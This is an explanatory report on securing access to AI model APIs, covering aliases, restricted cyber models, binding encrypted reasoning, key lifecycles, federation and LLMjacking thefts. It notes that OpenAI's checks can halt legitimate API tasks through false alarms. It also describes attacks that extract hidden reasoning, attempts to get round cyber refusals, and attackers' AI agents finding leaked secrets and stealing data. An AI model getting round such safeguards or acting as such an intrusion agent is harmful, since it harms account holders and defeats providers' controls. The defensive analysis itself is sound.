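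A fallback to a model with weaker safeguards is risky even when both models are in scope. A caller might be able to trigger the fallback by using up the first model's rate limit, and so choose when to reach the less protected model.

Aliases can give a key unintended access even when nothing fails. In LLM Gateway, a rule that allows an alias still applies when the alias moves to a new version, so the key gains access to a model that the insurer may not have tested. A rule that blocks an alias also follows it to the new version, which can be worse. Suppose an administrator finds a serious flaw in Scribe 5 and blocks "scribe-latest". When the alias moves to Scribe 6, the rule blocks Scribe 6 instead, and callers can again request Scribe 5 by name unless another rule prevents it. A rule meant to block a specific version should name that version.

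Routes have a similar weakness. Workato promotes the ability to change models and providers without rewriting applications, but this convenience also lets anyone who can edit a route change what every key on that route reaches. A route can also choose between models based on the complexity of the request. The insurer should therefore control who may edit routes as carefully as who may create keys.

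Regions are harder for a customer to check. Some cloud services use cross-region inference, processing a request in another region when the first is busy. The insurer's gateway sends the letter to an address in Frankfurt either way and can't detect which data centre runs the model. A region rule in the gateway controls only the address, so the insurer also needs a setting or a contract that keeps the processing in Europe.

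Finally, customers can often buy the same model from its developer, several cloud companies and aggregators, each with its own checks. After OpenAI disrupted the July copying campaign, it strengthened the protection of hidden reasoning on its own service. At the end of September, it had not yet extended the same protections to partner-hosted versions of its models, according to Tom's Hardware. Someone turned away by the developer can try another seller, so a restriction on a model is only as strict as its least careful seller. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring all sellers to apply equal checks.

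### Dangerous functions at the provider

Providers also use scope to keep dangerous abilities away from most customers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

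OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to offer its advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, has had two tiers since August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Blue is for defenders, while the higher tier, Red, gives approved customers more advanced models for simulated attacks.

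A quota would be a poor substitute for restricting which models a credential may reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network without planting a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's protected systems in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A monthly budget of $200 would therefore pay for a typical successful attack.

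The test gives a fair idea of what the restriction is meant to keep from the public, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended.

Restricting a function is harder than restricting a model. A security researcher and an attacker may both send requests to OpenAI's Astra, so the gateway can't tell them apart by destination. OpenAI has to judge what each request is for, which makes scope depend on the same uncertain judgements as a content filter. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, which is why OpenAI adds classifiers and monitors accounts.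 It also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so two customers using the same model may get different behaviour.

Mistakes in these judgements also affect honest customers. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A monitor that flags an action in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex may ask the user to review it, but a flagged task running through the API stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. If the insurer had an agent sorting claims overnight, a false alarm at midnight could leave the work undone until morning.

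A separate model makes the boundary easier to enforce, because the gateway can refuse every account that isn't on a list. OpenAI took this approach on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the conditions include stronger identity and account security, extra monitoring, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra will perform. Astra also has dangerous abilities, so OpenAI still has to keep checks on it. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI, after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra to the public in November, said access to the cybersecurity functions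 required separate verification.

Anthropic has released one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A customer's gateway has to treat the two names as separate destinations, because a rule that allowed all of Anthropic's models would let whoever held the key choose the level of safeguards.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open models and remove the safeguards. This objection is strong if open models are nearly as capable as the restricted one, because the restriction then hinders defenders and barely affects attackers. It is weaker if Astra can do things that no open model can. Even then, defenders are exposed while they wait months for approval, so the speed of approval matters as much as the restriction itself. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals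 take part in Daybreak, but that figure doesn't show how many applicants it turned away or how long the approved ones waited.

### Binding returned data to its source

A scope that applies only to new requests doesn't cover data the provider has already handed over. For example, OpenAI encrypts its models' hidden reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. This lets the model continue where it left off without OpenAI having to store the reasoning.

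Encrypting a model's reasoning stops the customer from reading it, but doesn't control who may send it back or which model may use it. Like an API key, an encrypted block works for anyone who holds it. In 2026, OpenAI and outside researchers found that people could expose hidden reasoning by using it outside the setting that produced it. The researchers found related weaknesses at Anthropic and Google, and could no longer carry out the attacks after reporting them.

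The remedy is to bind the data to its source. A standard way to do this is a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can calculate. The provider could compute

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(c, a, m, h)$$

where *K* is the provider's secret key, *c* is the encrypted reasoning, *a* is the account, *m* is the model and *h* is a fingerprint of the conversation so far. When the reasoning comes back, the provider repeats the calculation with the details of the new request. If the account, the model or the conversation has changed, the tags don't match and the provider discards the reasoning.

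The tag binds the reasoning to an account because the reasoning may contain another customer's private information. It also binds the reasoning to a model, because an older model may be worse at keeping it secret and could reveal what the newer model's safeguards protect. Binding the reasoning to the conversation keeps it with the task for which the model produced it.

OpenAI has introduced restrictions of this kind, though it may enforce them differently. It closed a path that could expose another user's reasoning. OKDiario reports that with GPT-6.2, reasoning is also tied to the conversation that produced it, and if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system drops the reasoning that followed. Older models can no longer read GPT-6.2's reasoning. Anthropic made a related change in Fable 5.1, which prevents new API accounts from altering the context before the model's reasoning, according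 to Inc. Russia.

It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from binding. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% in OpenAI's internal test concerned reasoning from an earlier prompt, which is where binding should help most. But OpenAI had also trained its models to resist extraction and added classifiers. Attacks on reasoning for the current request also became far less successful. Binding can't do much against those attacks because the reasoning is still in the right account, model and conversation. The other measures must have worked there, and they probably account for part of the larger fall too.

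Binding has drawbacks for honest customers. If the insurer's assistant falls back from GPT-6.2 to an older model halfway through a conversation, the older model continues without the earlier reasoning and may give a worse answer. An application that lets policyholders edit their previous messages will also lose reasoning. These losses seem tolerable, since the customer keeps the visible conversation and the model can reason through the problem again.

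### When the provider forwards the request

A customer's gateway controls where a request goes first, but not what the recipient then does with it. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work. Anthropic said that most of the fraudulent accounts Moonshot used for this appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

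The forwarded requests contained information that customers were unlikely to have chosen to send to an American company. The Free Press Journal describes a Kimi user who asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thought this user probably had links to the Chinese military. Requests forwarded by DeepSeek included working credentials for a Russian government database, and others contained material from a Chinese police system. Anthropic also found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users in at least twelve languages, according to Finance.ua's *DeepSeek і Moonshot AI потрапили під розслідування в Китаї*.

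Forwarding harms users even if nobody steals anything. The second company may keep the data longer, store it in another country or read it during an investigation. Anthropic evidently read some forwarded requests in this way before describing them in public. Users can't object if they don't know their data was forwarded, and an engineer won't know to change a password that has reached a stranger's server.

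These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic couldn't establish whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*, although several news reports state as fact that users didn't know. It is also unclear how many of the 12.1 million exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were customers' requests. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment sent outside normal business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

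China's internet regulator seems to have taken the claims seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say the regulator is investigating both companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that the regulator sent officials to their offices to interview executives and staff, and was worried that military, police and corporate information had reached the United States. An investigation doesn't prove the allegations, but a Chinese regulator has no obvious reason to help Anthropic by pursuing a story it thought baseless.

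If the insurer's own provider also forwarded letters elsewhere without notice, the insurer's gateway would show nothing unusual, because every letter would still go to the approved model at the approved address and get an answer. The insurer can demand a contract that forbids such forwarding, but it would struggle to detect a breach. It has more control over what it sends. A summariser rarely needs a claimant's name, address or policy number, so the gateway can remove them before sending the letter.

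## Credentials from issue to revocation

If a thief copies the letter summariser's key, the damage depends largely on how long the copy works. The insurance company and its provider both influence how long that is at eight stages in the key's life.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The key belongs to nobody in particular and outlasts the employee who made it | The insurer's administrator |
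| Delivery | Somebody copies the key from an email or a web page | The administrator and the programmer |
| Storage | A thief finds the key in source code or a database | The programmer, and whoever runs the gateway |
| Use | A thief uses the key at the same time as its owner | The insurer, by watching its spending |
| Rotation | An old copy works for years, or a careless change stops the service | The team that runs the application |
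| Expiry | A forgotten key keeps working | The administrator who sets the date |
| Revocation | The key still works after the insurer reports it stolen | The insurer, then the operator whose gateway accepts the key |
| Deletion | Somebody restores the key, or investigators can no longer identify it | The administrator |

### Issue, delivery and storage

Anthropic's *Authentication* describes two kinds of key with a definite owner. A personal key acts as one employee and stops working when that employee loses access to the organisation. A service account key acts as a named account for a program and works until it expires or an administrator revokes it or closes the account. Anthropic's older workspace keys have no such owner and keep working after their creator leaves. The insurer shouldn't run the summariser on a clerk's personal key, because the summariser would fail when the clerk left.

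The administrator then has to get the key to the program without anyone else seeing it. LLM Gateway displays a new key in full only once, so nobody can look it up later. Any visitor can read a key in a web page's code, so policyholders' browsers should call the insurer's server, which holds the key. For iPhone and Mac apps that call Claude directly, Anthropic uses an Apple service to check that the app is genuine, then gives the device an access token that lasts an hour.

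A gateway can store its own virtual keys more safely than the provider's key. LLM Gateway stores only a fingerprint of each new virtual key, calculated with a secret of its own, and compares it with the fingerprint of each incoming key. Someone who steals the fingerprints can't turn them back into keys. The provider's key can't be stored this way because the gateway has to send the original key to the provider. Cloudflare encrypts the provider keys it holds, but a gateway must be able to decrypt a key to use it, so an attacker who takes full control of the gateway may obtain the provider's key.

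A harmless key can also become dangerous later. Developers put Google API keys in public web pages to display maps, where the keys did little more than identify a project for billing. If someone later enabled the Gemini API in that project, the key could also reach Gemini, and the developer got no warning. Truffle Security found thousands of these keys on the public internet. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on 19 June 2026. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue*, Google was also replacing its standard keys with "auth keys", which act as a service account, and planned to reject all standard keys by September. However, Google acknowledges that Google Cloud's usage figures for service accounts leave out requests made with auth keys.

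### What a stolen key can cost

If a key has a spending cap of *C* per day and a thief can use it for *D* days, the loss *L* is at most

$$L \le C \times D$$

If a stolen credential has a spending cap of $200 a day and the theft goes unnoticed for three days, it can cost at most $600. Without a cap, the same theft would cost $138,000 at MITRE's estimate of $46,000 a day.

Halving either the cap or the time reduces the $600 to $300. But the cap has to leave enough for the summariser's own work. If the summariser normally spends $50 a day, a thief who leaves that amount unused can take $150 a day. A thief who uses up the whole cap will stop the summariser, which may be how the insurer discovers the theft.

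The time *D* has three parts:

$$D = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{lag}}$$

Three delays keep a stolen key usable: the time the insurer takes to notice the theft, the time it then takes to revoke the key, and the time before the revocation takes effect everywhere. Spending alerts shorten the first delay, and written instructions for the night staff on how to revoke a key shorten the second. Only the operator of the gateway that accepts the key can shorten the third.

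The formula can be wrong for short periods and for caps that reset at a fixed time. A thief who spends $10 a minute uses up the day's $200 in 20 minutes, so revoking the key after an hour saves none of that day's money, while revoking it after five minutes limits the loss to $50. If the cap resets at midnight, a thief who holds the key for three full days starting one afternoon could use up the cap on four calendar days, for a total of $800. The formula also measures only money. A thief whose stolen key can read uploaded files may copy them in the first minute while spending almost nothing.

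LLM Gateway can cap each key's usage over any period from an hour to a year. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the insurer can approximate this by giving the summariser its own workspace or project. The key should work only there. Some Anthropic keys work in several workspaces, and the caller specifies one in each request, so a thief could use up each workspace's limit in turn.

### Three kinds of credential compared

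The insurer could give the summariser the provider's API key, a virtual key from its own gateway, or short-lived access tokens that the summariser obtains by proving which program it is.

| Credential | What a thief gains | How long the thief keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived API key from the provider | Direct use of the model, outside the insurer's gateway and its log | Until someone revokes it, possibly years |
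| Virtual key | Use through the insurer's gateway, within that key's limits and on the record | Until someone revokes it or its expiry date, if it has one |
| Short-lived access token | Whatever the program may do at the provider | Until it expires, usually within an hour |

A virtual key can last as long as a provider's key. LLM Gateway's keys, for example, never expire by default. Users can set an expiry date only in the dashboard, so a company that creates keys automatically, perhaps one for each customer, can't automate their expiry dates. LLM Gateway does flag active keys that nobody has used for 30 or 90 days.

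The virtual key's main advantage is that it limits what a thief can reach. It also makes the provider's key easier to replace, because the insurer changes it only at the gateway, not in every application. But the gateway becomes a more attractive target, since one break-in could expose the keys to every provider the insurer uses.

The insurer can combine virtual keys with short-lived access tokens to reduce that risk. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how a program on Microsoft's cloud can obtain OpenAI access tokens without storing a long-lived secret. If the insurer ran its gateway there, the gateway would hold no permanent OpenAI key for an attacker to steal. Applications can also use this method to authenticate to a gateway, and OpenRouter accepts it from customers on its Business and Enterprise plans.

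### Exchanging an identity for an access token

The method is workload identity federation, in which the provider relies on another organisation to identify a workload, or running program. Suppose the summariser runs on a cloud platform. An administrator registers the platform with the provider, creates a service account for the summariser and writes a rule that connects the platform to that account. The exchange then works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*.

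1. The platform gives the summariser an identity token, a signed statement that names the platform and the program and has an expiry time. Only the platform has the private key needed to sign it.
2. The summariser sends the identity token to Anthropic, with the reference numbers of the rule and the service account.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the platform's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It also checks the dates and every condition in the rule.
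4. If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token that acts as the service account.
5. The summariser attaches the access token to each request, and Anthropic applies the workspace's rate limits as it would for an API key.
6. Shortly before the access token expires, the summariser repeats the exchange with a new identity token.

When step 3 fails, Anthropic always returns the same uninformative error so that a stranger can't work out the rule by repeated guessing. Administrators can usually find the reason in the console, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*.

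The rule sets the access token's maximum life, *s*, which can be between one minute and 24 hours and is an hour by default. Anthropic also limits it to twice the time left on the identity token, *r*, but never goes below a minute. In seconds, the life is

$$\ell = \max\bigl(60,\ \min(s,\ 2r)\bigr)$$

If the rule allows an hour and the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* sets a maximum of one hour and doesn't let an access token expire after the identity token exchanged for it, so at OpenAI the same access token would last at most ten minutes.

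An attacker might copy the identity token instead. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token with a serial number only once, so a copy made after the exchange can't be used. If the attacker uses the token first, the summariser's attempt fails and leaves an entry in the console. That entry alone doesn't prove theft, because a program that retries with the same identity token produces the same entry.

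The security of federation depends on the platform that issues identity tokens and the rule that decides which ones to accept. The insurer's programmers might keep their code on GitHub, which can also run automated jobs. A rule that accepts jobs from any branch of a project would let anyone who can start a job on an experimental branch obtain an access token. OpenAI recommends exact conditions over broad patterns, and its worked example accepts only the main branch. Anthropic warns that a permanent secret earlier in the chain can undo the benefit of federation. Someone who stole a permanent cloud login with permission to request identity tokens could keep obtaining new access tokens until the login was revoked.

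The old API key can also stay in use unnoticed. If a program's environment contains both an API key and the federation settings, Anthropic's software uses the key. An insurer that sets up federation but forgets to remove the key gains nothing, although everything appears to work.

Federation also makes the summariser depend on another service. Anthropic's software first tries to renew an access token two minutes before it expires, and reports an error if it still can't do so with 30 seconds left. A platform fault lasting through those 90 seconds could therefore stop the summariser, which would have kept running with an ordinary API key.

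### Binding an access token to its holder

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use an access token, but the thief can still use it until it expires. Someone who can read the program's memory could also steal a new one every hour.

Binding an access token to a key makes a copied token useless without that key, even before the token expires. In one standard method, DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), the program keeps a private key and uses it to sign a statement sent with every request. The gateway accepts the token only with a signature from that key, which a thief who finds the token in a log can't produce. Binding doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program's computer, because the intruder can make the program sign.

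OpenAI offers something close to binding for programs that identify themselves with a certificate, a digital document linked to a private key. Such a program must present both an access token and an accepted certificate with its API requests. However, OpenAI checks the two separately and doesn't tie the token to a particular certificate. Somebody with a stolen token and a different accepted certificate, such as an employee who runs another of the insurer's programs, could presumably use them together. OpenAI also doesn't check the usual lists of revoked certificates during the exchange, so an insurer that has lost a certificate needs to change its settings at OpenAI as well.

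An IP address restriction is a cruder form of binding. It stops a thief outside the insurer's network from using the credential, but not one already inside it.

### Expiry dates for ordinary keys

Many programs will keep using ordinary keys, which can at least have an expiry date. Anthropic offers presets from three hours to 30 days, a custom period or no expiry, and nobody can change the choice afterwards. If a key was created to last at least 14 days, Anthropic emails its creator a week before it expires. Keys created to last less than a week expire without an email.

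Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, offers short-term and long-term API keys. According to the AWS documentation page *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, a short-term key lasts at most 12 hours and works in only one region. A long-term key lasts at least a day and can be set never to expire, but AWS recommends it only for trying out the service. Google Cloud gave similar advice in 2025, recommending API keys for testing and credentials from the program's own environment for production.

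Administrators can also stop colleagues from creating keys that never expire. AWS (2025) introduced settings that control which types of key people may create and when the keys expire. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral let an organisation set a maximum key lifetime. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* states that its limit is off by default and applies only to new keys. If the insurer set a 90-day maximum on Mistral today, a two-year-old key with no expiry date would still work, so the administrator would have to find and delete the old keys separately.

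### Changing a key without stopping the service

If the insurer revokes the summariser's key before installing a new one, unsummarised letters pile up. The usual solution is to let the old and new keys both work for a while. The administrator creates the new key, the programmer installs it everywhere the summariser runs, and the administrator deletes the old key after checking that nothing still uses it. Oracle's *Use API Keys for OCI Generative AI Models* (2026) describes keys that each come with two interchangeable secrets for this purpose.

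During the overlap, a thief with the old key still has access. If each key has its own cap of $200 a day, someone who stole both could spend $400 a day. The insurer should therefore limit the overlap to hours or days, and skip the overlap if it believes a thief has the old key. In that case, it can use LLM Gateway's "roll" function, which replaces the secret and blocks the old one immediately while preserving the key's limits and history. Every program that still has the old secret fails until somebody updates it.

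### Why a revoked key may still work

Deleting a key changes one central record, but many servers may be deciding whether to accept that key. Checking the record for every request would slow them down, so each server may cache, or temporarily store, its last decision. If a server keeps decisions for ten minutes, a thief can use a revoked key there for up to ten more minutes. Keeping decisions for less time shortens this period but requires more checks.

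*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports Leon's measurements of this delay for the security company Aikido. He deleted a Google API key and kept sending three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. In ten trials, the last successful request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. The decline was erratic. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

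Google had stated in its console that a deleted key could no longer make requests. According to Leon, Google considers the delay a known property of the system and declined to fix it. Yet he found that Gemini's newer keys stopped working after about a minute and Google's service account keys after about five seconds, so faster revocation is evidently possible at Google's scale. He advises customers to assume that deleting an older key takes 30 minutes and to monitor the key's usage during that time.

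Even a short delay before a revocation takes effect can matter if the key can be used to create other keys. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. After revoking such a key, the insurer also has to look for any credentials the thief made with it.

Federation has a revocation delay too. According to Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule*, withdrawing a rule stops new exchanges immediately, but access tokens already issued work until they expire. A thief could therefore keep using a stolen token with a 24-hour life for almost a day, far longer than a deleted Google key. An insurer that uses federation should choose the shortest token life that works for its programs. Anthropic does this when Claude has to identify itself to customers' systems. By Anthropic's account, nobody can revoke the identity tokens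 it uses, but they last only ten minutes.

If the insurer isn't sure that a key has leaked, it can disable the key first, since Anthropic and LLM Gateway let administrators switch a disabled key back on. Deletion at Anthropic is permanent, though the key stays in the list for later investigation. Google lets customers restore deleted keys, but its usage graph groups requests from all deleted keys under a single "unknown" label, so an investigator may struggle to tell a thief's requests from those of an old program that nobody updated.

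### Whether to replace keys on a schedule

Many companies replace their keys at fixed intervals even when they have no sign of theft. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) argues that regular rotation limits the life of a leaked key. That's true, but the benefit depends on how quickly the company would have noticed the leak anyway.

Suppose the insurer replaces a key every *P* days and would notice a theft after *D* days, where *D* is no longer than *P*. If the theft is equally likely at any point between two replacements, the thief has access for an average of

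$$D - \frac{D^2}{2P}$$

days. With replacement every 90 days and three days to notice, the average is 2.95 days. Rotation has saved 0.05 days, or 72 minutes, worth $10 at a steady $200 a day. If the insurer took 60 days to notice, the average would fall to 40 days and rotation would save $4,000. If it would never have noticed, rotation would end the theft after 45 days on average, at a cost of $9,000.

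Scheduled key rotation mainly defends against thefts that nobody notices. It does little against thieves who act quickly, such as the LiteLLM attackers, who were testing stolen logins within hours. It also fails if the thief can still read the location from which the program gets its new key.

Rotating keys by hand can cause an outage if a programmer misses a copy of the old key. Software can rotate them instead, but it needs a credential that can create and delete others. Infisical, which sells a tool for managing secrets, requires an OpenAI admin key to rotate OpenAI credentials, and Doppler's *OpenAI* describes a similar requirement for a rival product. OpenAI doesn't accept federated access tokens for its administrative functions, so the tool has to hold a long-lived admin key. An insurer with two or three application keys might reasonably decide that the risk of storing an admin key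 outweighs the benefit of automatic rotation.

Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, offers support for both sides of the argument. In its digital identity guidelines, NIST tells organisations to make people change passwords only when there is evidence of compromise, not at regular intervals. People tend to choose weak replacements when they have to change passwords often, but this problem doesn't affect keys that software generates at random. In its key management guidance, NIST recommends limiting how long cryptographic keys are used, partly to limit the damage if one leaks. An API key is more like a cryptographic key than a password, but that doesn't settle whether 90 days is the right interval.

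Expiry works better than a rotation schedule for temporary access because the key stops working without anyone having to remember it. A contractor's key that has no expiry date and is never rotated works indefinitely. The drawback of expiry is an outage if the contractor is still working and nobody has arranged a new key.

Leak detection works better than scheduled rotation when a key appears somewhere a scanner searches. GitHub blocks code that contains recognisable secrets before it reaches a project. GitGuardian's *AWS Bedrock Long-term API key* lists ways to check whether a leaked key still works and to revoke it. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* says that auth keys let Google quickly disable keys it detects as leaked. If detection takes an hour, rotating keys every 90 days adds almost no protection. But a scanner won't find a key that a thief copied from a server and never published,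 and rotation may eventually cut that thief off.

For the insurer, the best choice seems to be federation wherever its programs support it, with expiry dates for temporary keys. That should leave only a few long-lived keys, which staff can replace by hand every few months. Replacing them also tests whether staff know where each key is and can change it without an outage, as they will have to when a key leaks.

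## Stolen keys and breached gateways

Security companies use the name LLMjacking for running AI models on someone else's account without permission. Since 2024 they have investigated enough of these thefts to test the controls described so far. Nearly all of these companies sell protection against such thefts, which gives them a reason to publish their most alarming numbers.

### Stolen cloud logins

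*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), published in May 2024 by the cloud security company Sysdig, gave the first account of the practice. Intruders broke into a server running web software with a known flaw, copied the cloud logins they found there and used them to reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. It sent only the requests needed to learn each login's access and quota, and it checked whether the account owner was recording prompts. Some requests appeared to come from OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the keys. Brucato inferred that the intruders meant to sell access.

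Brucato's best-known figure, a loss of over $46,000 a day, is a worst-case calculation. Amazon's initial quota let an account process 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and he used an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens. That comes to $8 a minute per region, or $11,520 a day, so a thief who used the full quota in four regions all day would run up $46,080 in charges. This appears to be the estimate that MITRE records. A customer that needed only one region could have cut the worst case by three-quarters by blocking the others.

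Later in 2024, Sysdig estimated that abuse of a more expensive Claude model could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, and it counted more than 85,000 Bedrock requests on 11 July, according to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*. Intruders had also begun to enable models that the account's owner had never turned on.

Actual bills have since reached that level. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated this year. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reported that charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. These bills are stronger evidence than a calculation, but companies tend to call in investigators after serious incidents, so a typical theft may cost much less.

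In a case reported in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about 1,040 calls a minute at $2 each. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5, so a request limit of that size would not have stopped the thief. A spending cap of $200 a day would have stopped the thief in about six seconds if the provider counted spending immediately, or after about $31,000 in charges if its figures arrived 15 minutes late. At this thief's pace, charges would have reached six figures in about 48 minutes, whereas TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that this can happen in six minutes.

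The thief was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sells "unlimited" access for about $60 a month. Google argues that Jet Night could profit at that price only with stolen keys. Relays can also cut their costs with free credits, shared subscriptions and weaker models, so the price alone doesn't prove this, and the calls made with a victim's keys are better evidence.

Most of the intruders Google studied got in with a stolen cloud login. In several incidents the victim's AI services were off, and the intruders turned them on. Such a victim might have no AI budget, no gateway and nobody watching for AI charges. One intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts to get round rate limits. Only a limit on the whole organisation works against this tactic, and nobody should be able to raise it with an ordinary login.

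### Keys in public places

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that a group was generating illicit content with customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service, which provides OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The company sued ten people that December. Early reports differed on how the group had obtained the keys. Security Affairs' *Microsoft took legal action against crooks* called the method unknown, while ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* said the keys came from public websites. In February 2025, a Microsoft lawyer said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*. Customers had apparently published the keys by mistake.

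Information Security Buzz reported that some members of the group wrote the tools and others distributed them to users, who produced material that included intimate images of people without their consent. A server allegedly forwarded users' requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys and made the requests look like ordinary customer traffic (Schneier, 2025, *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*). Microsoft's court complaint describes an Azure version and a Google Cloud version of the same reverse-proxy software that Sysdig had seen.

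Microsoft revoked the group's access and asked for permission to seize its website, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. A spending cap on the stolen keys would have protected the customers from a large bill but done little for the people in the images, because a single image can do serious harm and costs very little to make.

It's harder to say how common such leaks are. In November 2025, Wiz, which sells cloud security, found verified leaks of secrets on GitHub at 65% of the leading AI companies it studied. ThreatCluster's *AzureOpenAI* says the sample was the Forbes AI 50, a list of private AI companies, but 65% of 50 isn't a whole number, so Wiz may have left some out. Comparitech's *65% of leading AI firms found leaking secrets on GitHub* adds that some secrets were in deleted copies of projects or in employees' personal projects, where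 a company might not look. The figure counts companies and covers many kinds of secret, so it doesn't show how many working AI keys were public.

In a widely reported count, IBM, which also sells security services, found over 300,000 ChatGPT credentials that password-stealing malware exposed in 2025, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Security This Week* (2026). A ChatGPT login lets a thief read someone's conversations, but it isn't an API key, and some of the passwords may no longer have worked.

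### Automated searches

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) describes attackers using an agentic AI tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which let a program sign in to a company's cloud systems. ARTEX's author published it in July for authorised security testing. In one case Microsoft observed, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, five minutes after it started its search.

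The five-minute figure comes from a single case and isn't an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out. It is also counted from the start of the search, when the secret might already have been public for years, so it doesn't measure the time from leak to abuse. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) links the case to a tool called ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to AI agents in general. Microsoft sells security software, but it also runs the systems the attackers entered, so it could see both ends of the theft.

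The attackers' agents used working application secrets to enter companies' cloud accounts and steal API keys for AI services, among other things, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The insurance company could therefore lose an AI key because a programmer published another kind of secret, even if its public code contained no AI keys.

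A programmer who publishes a key by mistake must revoke it, because deleting it from the code does not stop others from finding it. GitGuardian, which sells leak detection, planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub project and pointed an ARTEX agent at it. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated the project. One was an Amazon key that the next change to the code had removed, but the agent could still find it because GitHub keeps earlier versions. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery.

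Attackers can also use stolen AI keys to find more keys. In October and early November, some attackers' agents sent requests to decoy AI services that Amazon had set up, and the requests contained records of the attackers' campaigns. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports Amazon's finding that one campaign used stolen AI access to steal more credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a criminal who sells a hacking tool that runs on keys the buyer has stolen. A thief with the insurer's key could therefore attack other companies at the insurer's expense, and a small spending cap would limit those attacks without preventing them.

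### Servers without a key

A company can also run an openly published model on its own computers, using software such as Ollama or vLLM. If the server accepts unauthenticated requests from the internet, anyone who finds its address can use the model without stealing a key.

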